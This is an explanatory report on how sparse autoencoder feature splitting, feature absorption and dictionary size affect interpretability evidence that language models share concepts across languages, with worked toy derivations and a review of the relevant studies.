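# Multilingual features in sparse autoencoders: how feature splitting, absorption and dictionary size affect the evidence for shared concepts

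## What is a multilingual feature, and what is claimed about it?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers, and then predicts the next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability studies the intermediate numbers. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few simple parts, called features. Many features respond to a recognizable subject, such as a particular bridge or plural nouns. A multilingual feature responds to the same subject in several languages.

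Researchers have inferred from such features that the model learned a concept once and applies it in every language, instead of learning it separately for each. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* that if languages share concepts, edits to a model in one language should often carry over to others. Sharing would also help explain why training against toxic output in one language works in others. They see a possible drawback too, because two languages may attach different connotations to the same grammatical category.

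### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and many more in large models. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers share. The values in the residual stream for a given piece of text are that text's activations.

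*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which the representations of equivalent sentences in different languages converge in the middle layers, then separate again toward the output language near the end. Much of the SAE work on shared concepts uses the residual stream at the middle layer, where sharing is most likely to show.

Reading a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than its vectors have entries, so that each neuron carries part of several concepts. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions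 but many more nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlap between them causes little interference when few concepts are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that tiny networks with five inputs and two dimensions could represent more than two of the inputs once each input was rarely active.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and activations further along that direction express the concept more strongly. Barez and colleagues treat this idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have found concepts with curved or otherwise nonlinear layouts, and neurons can mix meanings for reasons other than superposition. SAEs rely on the same linear assumption, so they might recover only fragments of a concept that a model stored nonlinearly.

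### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the activation vector for one token, with $d$ entries. An SAE has a much larger number $M$ of features. Its encoder computes how strongly each one is present:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

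To compute $f_i(x)$, the SAE takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, using row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ as the weights, then adds an offset and applies $\sigma$, which sets low results to zero. Feature $i$ fires when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The SAE then adds the feature's decoder direction $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction in proportion to $f_i(x)$. If one feature fires on an English word and on its Korean translation, it therefore contributes the same direction both times, though perhaps at different strengths.

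The literature uses "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for whatever the model holds. Because the dispute is about how these two differ, this report uses "feature" only for the SAE unit and "concept" for the meaning or grammatical property that researchers take it to stand for. The dictionary is the full set of directions the SAE learns.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

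$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The term $S$ grows as more features fire, or fire more strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for a given training method and number of features, a sparser description is usually less faithful.

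There are three common ways to enforce sparsity.

- **L1 penalty:** $S$ is the sum of the feature strengths, which drives many of them to zero but also shrinks the ones that remain.
- **TopK:** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths on each token.
- **JumpReLU:** Rajamanoharan and colleagues give every feature its own learned threshold, set anything below it to zero, and penalize the number of active features directly.

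The SAE activation function varies between model families. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, the dictionaries for Google's Gemma models use JumpReLU while those for Qwen and Llama use TopK, so comparing Gemma with the other two also means comparing two kinds of SAE.

Dictionary size, or width, is the number of features, $M$. L0 is the average number of features active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, L0 is a few hundred and $M$ is roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

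Dictionary size and L0, the number of features active on a typical token, are separate settings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared several sparsity methods on dictionaries that all had 24,576 features for a vector of 768 entries. L0 ranged from 190 for a TopK dictionary to 831 for one of the JumpReLU settings. The JumpReLU figure is larger than the number of entries in the vector, so that SAE's description of a typical token was hardly sparse.

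A dictionary's stated size can also overstate how many features it uses, because some stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they did nothing to prevent it, and 7% die in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features, when they took countermeasures.

### How a feature comes to count as multilingual

To find out which features respond to meaning, researchers use parallel text, the same sentences in several languages, so that the language changes while the meaning stays constant. The standard collection is FLORES-200, which *No Language Left Behind* (2022) introduced. Professional translators rendered 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia projects into about 200 languages, and separate native-speaking reviewers assessed the translations. *DEPART* (2026) explains that without fixed content, a difference between two languages' activations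 may only reflect a difference in topic.

Researchers run every translation through the model, collect the activations at a chosen layer, pass them through the encoder, and record how often or how strongly each feature fires in each language. They then need a rule for assigning features to languages. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, rank features by how far the mean activation in one language exceeds the mean in the others. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) converts how often a feature is active in each language into shares and computes their entropy, which is low when the firing is concentrated in few languages. It then applies a relative threshold, fixed at 0.8 throughout, that allows a feature to belong to one language or several.

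A feature that fires often in French and occasionally in Thai may count as multilingual under one rule for classifying features and as French under another. The text used to test features is also imperfect. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports that other researchers found systemic problems in the FLORES translations for four African languages. If a feature doesn't fire on a bad translation, the cause may be the translation rather than the model.

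Averages over general text also work better for features that fire all the time in one language than for features that represent specific concepts. A feature for a particular bridge fires on very few tokens of any corpus, so its average will be close to zero in every language. Work on specific concepts therefore needs text that researchers select for the concept, or text with labels. Brinkmann and colleagues used labeled sentences from 23 languages, in which linguists had marked the grammatical properties of each word.

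### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who reports a multilingual feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may mean only that the feature fires on text about the bridge in several languages, and activations are enough to establish that. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested such a feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed English text in parentheses so the English name could not trigger the feature. On every example, it had the highest average activation of any feature.

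Even this modest claim requires both that the bridge is present whenever the feature fires and that the feature fires whenever the bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues checked the first condition by having another model grade about a thousand activations, but found the second much harder to measure. The second matters more for a claim about many languages, because a feature that missed a third of all Korean mentions of the bridge could still get a perfect score on the first check.

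A stronger claim is that the model has one direction for the bridge, the same in every language. The feature's firing in several languages does not establish this. The dictionary reconstructs the activations only approximately (the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance), so a Korean-specific part of the concept could be in the unexplained remainder. It could also be in another feature that nobody examined. Barez and colleagues illustrate the general point with refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline requests. Researchers found a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing, but this does not show that the model represents refusal only in that way.

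Evidence that a concept has a single direction across languages would need to include separate estimates in each language that point the same way, and a search that finds no additional directions. Researchers can search by ablation, removing the shared direction from the activations and checking whether the concept can still be recovered from what remains. If it can be recovered in Korean but not in English, Korean has at least one additional direction for the concept.

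The third claim is that the model uses the direction to compute its output. Only an intervention can support this, and it has to work in each language the claim covers. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. I give this result limited weight as evidence for the third claim, because an activation so far outside the normal range shows that the direction *can* change the output, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary text.

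Removing the feature at its ordinary strength and finding that the output gets worse in every language would come closer to showing that the model uses it in all of them. Brinkmann and colleagues found in their experiments that some features that strongly affected a probe (a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations) had no comparable effect on the text the model generated. So a concept can be readable from the activations even if that direction doesn't drive what the model writes.

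### Shared features, per-language variants and language-identity features

A shared feature fires, or has effects, for the same concept in several languages. Brinkmann and colleagues found that feature 22860 was among the most influential for detecting grammatical gender in all 15 languages in their study that mark it.

A per-language variant responds to one concept in only one language. In the same study, the researchers listed the 32 features with the most influence on the probe for each concept and language. Features that appeared on the list for only one language are candidate per-language variants, but the cutoff makes them uncertain because a feature ranked 33rd for German would look unrelated to German.

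A language-identity feature marks which language a text is in, regardless of its content. Deng and colleagues found that feature 13788, at layer 10 of the small model Gemma 2 2B, has a high mean activation on Chinese text and a low one on text in the other nine languages they tested.

Variants and identity features are easy to confuse, because both fire in one language only. Text that lacks the concept separates them:

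| Feature | French text with the concept | English text with the concept | French text without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | fires | fires | silent |
| French variant | fires | silent | silent |
| French language-identity feature | fires | silent | fires |

A model can have a "this is French" feature and still share all its concepts across languages. Suppose a French sentence and its English translation both mention a bridge. The autoencoder might reconstruct the activation at the French token as a bridge direction plus a French direction, and at the English token as the same bridge direction plus an English direction. A model that writes in several languages has to keep track of which one it is writing in, so some language marker should exist even if everything else is shared. Evidence against sharing would have to come from per-language variants of a concept, such as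 separate bridge features for French and English.

If a dictionary contains a French bridge feature and a separate English one, the model may have two directions, or it may have one that the SAE has split between two features. The loss doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and contains no term for meaning or language. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal no structure.

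Features can also split by context within one language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found one feature for apostrophes that mainly predicts a following "s", another for contractions such as "they'll", and another for those such as "won't".

A dictionary with too few features might cause the opposite error, covering two neighboring directions, one French and one English, with a single feature that looks shared. The training text may matter as well. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English favor English structure and represent links between languages weakly. Whether a concept shows up as one feature or several therefore depends on both the model and the dictionary, and it is difficult to work out how much each contributes.

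## Why would a dictionary split one shared concept by language?

An SAE can learn separate French and English features for bridges even when the model has a single bridge direction for both languages. In feature splitting, one feature is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger or sparser dictionary. Templeton and colleagues saw one San Francisco feature become two and then eleven as the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries grew. A split by language can come from the sparsity penalty, a real difference in how the model represents the languages, or the mix of languages in the dictionary's training text.

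### How the sparsity penalty rewards a split

The derivation below is an illustration with round numbers, and nobody has measured them in a model. Let the activation on one token be the sum of $n$ concept directions, each at strength $a$, and one language direction at strength $b$:

$$x = a\,c_1 + a\,c_2 + \dots + a\,c_n + b\,\ell$$

All the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The vector $\ell$ is the French direction on French tokens and the English direction on English tokens, but the concept directions are the same in both languages, so this model shares all its concepts by construction.

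Real models may have roughly this structure. *Multilingual Steering by Design* cites earlier work on the multilingual model XLM-R, where languages occupied approximately parallel regions of activation space, separated by "language vectors". Shifting an activation along one of these vectors changed the model's predictions.

A dictionary can rebuild $x$ in two ways. It can store concepts and languages separately, with one feature per concept and one per language. Then $n+1$ features fire, and their strengths add up to

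$$na + b$$

Or it can fold the language direction into the concept features, so that it has a French bridge feature, an English bridge feature, and so on for every concept. Only $n$ features fire, and each one supplies its concept plus an equal share of the language direction, which is the vector $a\,c_i + (b/n)\,\ell$. By Pythagoras that vector has length $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/n^2}$. Decoder directions have length 1, so the strength of each feature has to equal that length, and the total is

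$$n\sqrt{a^2 + \frac{b^2}{n^2}} = \sqrt{(na)^2 + b^2}$$

Both dictionaries rebuild $x$ perfectly, so the sparsity penalty alone decides between them. The folded total is the long side of a right triangle whose other two sides are $na$ and $b$. The long side is always shorter than the other two put together, so folding always has the lower L1 cost, whatever the values of $n$, $a$ and $b$. With $a = b = 1$:

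| Concepts active ($n$) | L1 cost, stored separately | L1 cost, folded | Saving | Saving as a share of the separate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 29% |
| 3 | 4 | 3.16 | 0.84 | 21% |
| 10 | 11 | 10.05 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 100 | 101 | 100.00 | 1.00 | 1% |

As more features are active, the relative saving shrinks, and in dictionaries with an L0 of a few hundred it would be well under 1%. The absolute saving instead rises toward $b$, the full penalty for the language feature that no longer has to fire. Because the saving can't exceed $b$, there is little incentive to split at layers where the model represents language only weakly.

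Without the unit-length condition, an SAE could lower the L1 penalty without limit by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each strength by the length of its decoder direction inside the penalty. If the penalty counts strengths alone, folding reduces it even further. At $n = 1$, a decoder direction of length 1.41 lets the feature fire at strength 1, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1 instead of to 1.41. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use a penalty of this kind in their proof about absorption, where a general feature does not fire because a narrower one has taken over its direction.

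The encoder can handle the folded scheme too. The French bridge feature must fire only on French text that mentions the bridge. With $a = b = 1$, a row of weights that adds the bridge direction to the French direction, with an offset of −1, gives 1 when both are present. Otherwise it gives zero or less, and the feature doesn't fire. Scaling the row up slightly gives the exact strength the decoder needs.

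None of this depends on an L1 penalty. A penalty on the number of active features, as in JumpReLU dictionaries, also favors $n$ features over $n+1$. In a TopK dictionary with $k = n$, the folded scheme fits everything in, while the separate scheme must leave something out, and dropping the language feature leaves a squared error of $b^2$. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves a small version of this for two perpendicular features that sometimes occur together and an SAE with two units, only one of which can activate at a time. The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error mixes the two features in its units, even though the training objective contains no sparsity penalty.

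### Why a limited dictionary pushes the other way

Covering 1,000 concepts in 10 languages takes 1,010 features if a dictionary stores concepts and languages separately, and 10,000 if it folds language into each concept feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the same trade-off with three colors and three shapes. Six features cover the colors and shapes separately, with two active for a blue square, while nine features cover every combination, with one active. They argue that the sparsity penalty pushes larger dictionaries toward the combinations. When they swapped features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones, the number of active features per token (L0) fell on average.

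Whether folding is worthwhile depends on what else the dictionary could do with the extra 8,990 features. With ten active concepts, $a = b = 1$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, folding everything lowers the average loss by about 0.095 per token. A new feature for a concept that the dictionary doesn't yet cover removes a squared error of 1 each time the concept occurs and adds 0.1 in penalty, for a net gain of 0.9. The 8,990 features are better used for missing concepts as long as those concepts each occur more often than about once in 85,000 tokens. Once only rarer concepts are left, folding lowers the loss more, which is a reason to expect more splitting in larger dictionaries even when the model stays the same. Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* raised a related concern, that an L1 penalty might fill a dictionary with common combinations and crowd out some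 rarer features.

A dictionary can also fold only some concepts. Suppose every token carries exactly one of ten very common concepts, such as ten parts of speech. The dictionary could store French nouns, English nouns, French verbs and so on, and leave the other 990 concepts shared. That takes 1,090 features, only 80 more than storing all concepts separately from language. With ten active concepts, the L1 penalty is 10.41, against 11 for separate storage and 10.05 for complete folding. The extra features therefore give about 60% of the reduction from complete folding, and by the same arithmetic as before they are worth adding once the missing concepts are rarer than about one token in 1,200. If this illustration is roughly right, a growing dictionary should split broad grammatical concepts by language long before it splits the concept of a particular bridge. Finding shared features for landmarks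 but separate ones for French and English nouns therefore wouldn't tell us much about how the model treats the two kinds of concept.

Experiments on toy data, where researchers know the true features, support both halves of this account. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) used data built from two sets of two features, with one feature from each set in every example. A dictionary needs four entries to store either the four features or their four possible combinations. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations. In one group of five training runs, only one run recovered any true feature. The SAEs often still learned combinations when three quarters of the examples contained just one feature.

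They point out that this is a very special case, and they expect SAEs to recover the true features when the sets are large and each combination is rare. For example, two sets of ten contain 20 features but allow 100 combinations. Chanin and colleagues tested something close to the opposite case, with four features that occurred independently and an SAE with four units. It recovered all four features perfectly, but it had no spare units in which to store combinations. A multilingual dictionary is somewhere between these toy cases, and nobody knows the true number of concepts, so we can't calculate in advance where a given dictionary falls.

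### Where the derivation breaks down

The folded scheme gives each concept feature a fixed share of the language direction, so it is exact only when every token has the same number of active concepts. If the dictionary folds for ten concepts and a token has eight, the features supply only 80% of the language direction and leave 4% of its squared length unexplained. The error can be much larger when few concepts are active. If the dictionary folds for two concepts and a French token has four, the features add twice as much of the French direction as they should, which is as bad as leaving it out. These are also the cases where folding gives the biggest relative saving.

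Feature strengths also vary in real models, while a folded feature fixes the ratio between its concept and its language. The toy evidence suggests that this mismatch protects the separate scheme only weakly. Anders and colleagues found that SAEs learned combinations more cleanly when the strengths of the two features varied independently. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of a general feature in their toy model, the narrower feature still absorbed it, and the general feature fired weakly as a correction.

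The derivation also assumes one language direction per token. If a French quotation inside an English sentence activates both the French and English directions, the separate scheme needs one more feature. The folded scheme needs either a new version of each concept for that pair of languages or both existing versions of every active concept. With three concepts, the second option uses six active features against the separate scheme's five, so folding loses its advantage. Related languages can increase folding's advantage. *Multilingual Steering by Design* found that, in Gemma 2 9B, the vectors for languages in the same family correlate strongly and that all the languages also share a common component. A dictionary might therefore store a Romance feature alongside a French one. Each French token would then activate two language features, and folding would remove both.

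I assumed that language directions are perpendicular to concept directions. If the French direction has a positive cosine with the concept directions it accompanies, their sum is longer, so folding reduces the penalty less. At $n = 1$ and a cosine of 0.5, the penalty with folding is 1.73 instead of 1.41. With a negative cosine, folding would reduce the penalty more.

This argument assumes that the training text contains several languages. If every training token is English, the decoder's fixed offset, $b_{\text{dec}}$, can hold the English direction without a sparsity penalty, so there is no separate language feature whose penalty splitting could avoid. English-only dictionaries are still an unreliable basis for claims about sharing, because they were not trained on how French activations differ.

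A different training objective can change the incentive to split. *MetaSAEs* (2026) notes that reconstruction and sparsity do not directly penalize features that blend several concepts, and adds a term that does. It trains a second SAE alongside the first and penalizes directions that a few simpler ones can rebuild. A French bridge feature fits that description well. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges features in a tree, where a child feature can fire only if its parent does. A French bridge feature under a bridge parent would then add an active feature instead of replacing one. If the tree put it under a French parent, the number of active features would be $n+1$, the same as for separate storage, and the sparsity advantage would disappear. The derivation therefore applies to standard L1, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries but not to these designs.

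### When the model itself treats the languages differently

Now suppose that, instead of one direction for the bridge concept, the model has slightly different directions in French and English, with a cosine of 0.9 between them (an angle of about 26 degrees). If the bridge comes up equally often in both languages, the best single direction lies midway between the two. Its squared cosine with each is $(1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95$, so one shared feature leaves 5% of the squared length unexplained in each language.

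A dictionary with spare capacity can recover that 5% by learning a separate feature for each language. Only one of them fires on any given token, so the split takes up one more feature in the dictionary but doesn't increase L0. Keeping the shared feature and adding a small correction for each language would require two active features per token, with a total strength of about 1.20 instead of 1, so the sparsity penalty favors two separate bridge features here as well.

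Still, a second bridge feature recovers only about 5% of the squared error that a feature for a missing concept of the same frequency would recover. A dictionary would therefore tend to use one shared feature for the two bridge directions until the concepts it was missing were about twenty times rarer than the bridge.

### How the training text decides which features exist

The balance of languages also matters. If the cosine is still 0.9 but 90% of the mentions of the bridge are in English, the best single direction is close to the English one. It leaves about 0.2% of the squared length unexplained in English and about 16% in French. The feature would still fire on French mentions, but it would fit them less well, and someone looking at its activations could conclude that the model's concept of a bridge is mainly English.

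Frequency also affects whether a concept gets a feature. Templeton and colleagues searched their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for features that matched elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Concepts that were common in the training text usually had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. A concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. About 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were live, so its threshold was slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens.

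Suppose a multilingual concept comes up once per million tokens, with 90% of the mentions in English and 1% in Korean. The English mentions occur about once in 1.1 million tokens, which is common enough for a dictionary of that size to have a separate feature for them. The Korean mentions occur once in 100 million tokens, which is too rare. The dictionary might then contain an English feature for the concept and no Korean counterpart, even if the model uses one shared representation for both languages.

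The concept could still be present in the Korean reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that several broader features can together specify one thing, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" specify New York City. A Korean mention of the Golden Gate Bridge might similarly activate a suspension bridge feature, a San Francisco feature and a Korean feature. A search for a Korean Golden Gate Bridge feature would then find nothing, but this wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept in Korean.

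I am extending the finding beyond what the experiment tested. Templeton and colleagues estimated frequency by searching for single words, which they chose to have few other meanings, and they did not compare translations of the same word. They also trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's pretraining data, so they could not tell whether it is frequency in the dictionary's training data or in the model's that matters. If Korean was rare in the model's training text, the model may never have learned the concept well in Korean, but if Korean was rare only in the dictionary's training text, the missing feature is not evidence about the model.

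### The same split from different causes

Go back to the illustration with three active concepts and $a = b = 1$. If the dictionary folds the language direction into its concept features, the French and English versions of one concept have a cosine of

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2/n^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 1/9} = 0.9$$

This is the same cosine as in the example where the model has two bridge directions. A researcher who finds French and English bridge features at a cosine of 0.9 could be looking at a model with one shared concept and a language marker, or at a model with two concepts that have similar directions. As long as exactly three concepts are active, the two models can produce identical activations, and no dictionary could distinguish them at that layer. They differ on tokens with other numbers of active concepts. When only one is active, for example, the first model still adds the full language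 direction, while the second adds a third of it.

The sparsest description of a model's activations need not match how the model stores its concepts. The post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives an example in which the activations lie along a single curve. An SAE with 500 features can describe the curve well, with each feature covering a tiny segment and very few active at a time, even if the model doesn't represent 500 separate things. If a concept's position shifted gradually from one language to the next, a large enough dictionary could split it by language in the same way. The post argues that unless researchers also study what the model computes from its activations, they may struggle to separate properties of the model from properties of the text it processed. The same problem applies to language splits, because the sparsity penalty, the model and the training text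 can each produce one, and more than one of these causes may affect the same pair of features.

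## How can a shared feature stay silent in some languages?

A researcher who looks closely will usually notice feature splitting, but feature absorption is harder to detect. In absorption, a general feature stays in the dictionary, but a narrower feature fires in its place on some inputs. The general feature still looks like a clean detector for its concept, even though it misses those inputs. Chanin and colleagues named this effect and demonstrated it with English spelling. If it also happens between languages, a "plural" feature might fire on English, French and German plurals but stay silent on Spanish ones, even in a model that represents plurals the same way in all four.

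### Absorption in a model with four concepts

Chanin and colleagues began with artificial data, where they knew which directions an SAE ought to find. Each example was a vector of 50 entries, the sum of up to four perpendicular directions of length 1. One common direction was present in 25% of the examples and three rarer ones in 5% each. As the previous section noted, an SAE with four features recovered all of them when they occurred independently. The researchers then changed a single condition, so that one of the rare directions occurred only together with the common one. Words relate to their first letters in this way, since every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. The SAE now learned a different pattern:

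| Feature | When it fires (encoder) | What it adds to the reconstruction (decoder) |
|---|---|---|
| General | common direction present, dependent direction absent | common direction |
| Narrow | dependent direction present | common direction + dependent direction |
| The other two | their own direction present | their own direction |

The general feature has the correct decoder direction, but its encoder subtracts the dependent direction, so it goes silent whenever the dependent direction appears. The narrow feature compensates by adding both the general and the dependent directions.

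A short proof in the paper's appendix explains why training favors this pattern. Let $u$ be the common direction, $v$ the dependent one, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The general feature has encoder $u - \delta v$ and decoder $u$, and the narrow feature has encoder $v$ and decoder $v + \delta u$. When only $u$ is present, the general feature fires at strength 1 and the narrow one doesn't fire. When both are present, the strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

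$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

The reconstruction is exact for every value of $\delta$, so absorption does not increase the reconstruction error. The two strengths sum to $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty falls as $\delta$ rises. In the toy data, the common direction occurs alone in 20% of examples and with the dependent one in 5%, so complete absorption cuts the average penalty for this pair from 0.30 to 0.25.

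The proof's penalty counts only activation strengths, so it overstates how much absorption lowers the penalty. Absorption still lowers it when decoder directions must have length 1. It also requires no extra features once the narrow one exists, unlike combining a language with every concept.

Absorption can also be partial. In the run where Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the common direction, the general feature fired at 1.00 on the common direction alone, at 0.22 when both directions were present at full strength, and not at all when the common direction weakened to 0.75. In another run, where the dependent direction appeared without the common one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present, so the effect was weaker. The pattern also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of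 tokens and has no L1 penalty.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a language model, the researchers needed a concept they could check for on any token, and they chose the first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and took the activations at the word being tested (here, "dog"). They trained a probe for each letter on these activations, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder was most similar to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

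In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. Feature 6510 fired on most S-words in the test prompt but not on "short", although the probe could classify that word and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired instead.

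Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it on "short" damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the S component from feature 1085 and ablated what was left, the large effect vanished. So the model was using the S direction on "short" as it did on other S-words, but the dictionary represented that direction with a different feature. I find this the most convincing part of the paper because it rules out the possibility that the model gets "short" right through a separate mechanism.

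Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. When a feature split in a layer 0 dictionary, one feature fired on words with a lowercase "l" and another on words with a capital "L". A researcher who finds both can combine them into a complete detector. With absorption, a researcher who finds a feature that misses "short" and a few other words has no hint of where to look for the rest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes absorption as harder to measure than splitting.

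### Measuring how often it happens

Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate that runs in four steps.

1. They find the main features for a letter with a probe that may use only $k$ features. They raise $k$ by one as long as the extra feature improves F1 by more than 0.03, so that a pair such as lowercase and capital "L" counts as a split and not as absorption.
2. They collect the tokens that an ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features fires, sampling 200 if there are more.
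3. They estimate how much the model's answer would suffer from ablating each active feature. The yardstick is the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones.
4. They count a token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and beats the runner-up by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the ordinary probe classifies correctly. The thresholds are judgment calls, but the researchers expected any cosine cutoff between 0 and 0.05, or any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0, to work about as well. In a typical case, the absorbing feature had an effect above 6, and the effects of all other features were well below 0.5.

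They applied the measure to Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, to L1 dictionaries they trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and to TopK dictionaries for the Llama model. They found absorption in every dictionary. Among the Gemma Scope dictionaries, it was more common in the larger ones and in those with a lower L0, and it followed no obvious pattern across layers.

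Sparsity also changed the kind of error. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with a high L0. F1 peaked at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, but no dictionary matched the ordinary probe. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0. Raising L0 so that a feature misses fewer cases tends to produce more false positives. That would be a problem in multilingual work, because a feature that fires on unrelated text in ten languages can look shared.

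The absorption rate can't be measured past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because around layer 18 the model moves the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, and ablations at the word then have little effect. Chanin and colleagues also think the rate is probably an underestimate, because it doesn't count cases where several features absorb a direction together, or cases of partial absorption where the main feature still fires weakly.

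### A plural feature that skips Spanish

Now replace "starts with S" with plural number, and "short" with Spanish plurals. Every Spanish plural is a plural, so the two concepts stand in the same relation. Suppose the model uses one plural direction $u$ in every language, and also adds a direction $v$ that occurs only on Spanish plurals, perhaps because Spanish articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun. The proof then applies without change. With complete absorption the features behave as follows, leaving aside the features that mark each language:

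| Token | Plural direction in the model | "Plural" feature | "Spanish plural" feature | Plural direction in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English plural | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French plural | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spanish plural | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spanish singular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plural direction is equally strong in all three languages, and the reconstruction always contains it. Even without a direction $v$, the SAE could learn a Spanish plural feature that combines the plural direction with the model's marker for Spanish, by the argument in the previous section. The general feature would then not activate on Spanish plurals, for a slightly different reason.

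Counting the languages in which a feature is active can mislead a researcher about which concepts are shared. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires shared features to be active in at least four of six languages. If Spanish is one of the six, the plural feature passes with five languages, while the Spanish plural feature is active in only one. Methods that look for language-specific features would pick up the Spanish plural feature. One such method is SAE-LAPE, which *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) bases on how likely each feature is to be active. These results would suggest that five languages share a plural concept and Spanish has its own, which is false in this model.

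When absorption is partial, whether a feature counts as shared depends on the counting rule. If the general feature fires at 0.22 on Spanish plurals and 1.00 elsewhere, it would count as fully shared under a rule based on any firing, but would look much weaker in Spanish under a rule based on average strength, like the one Deng and colleagues used.

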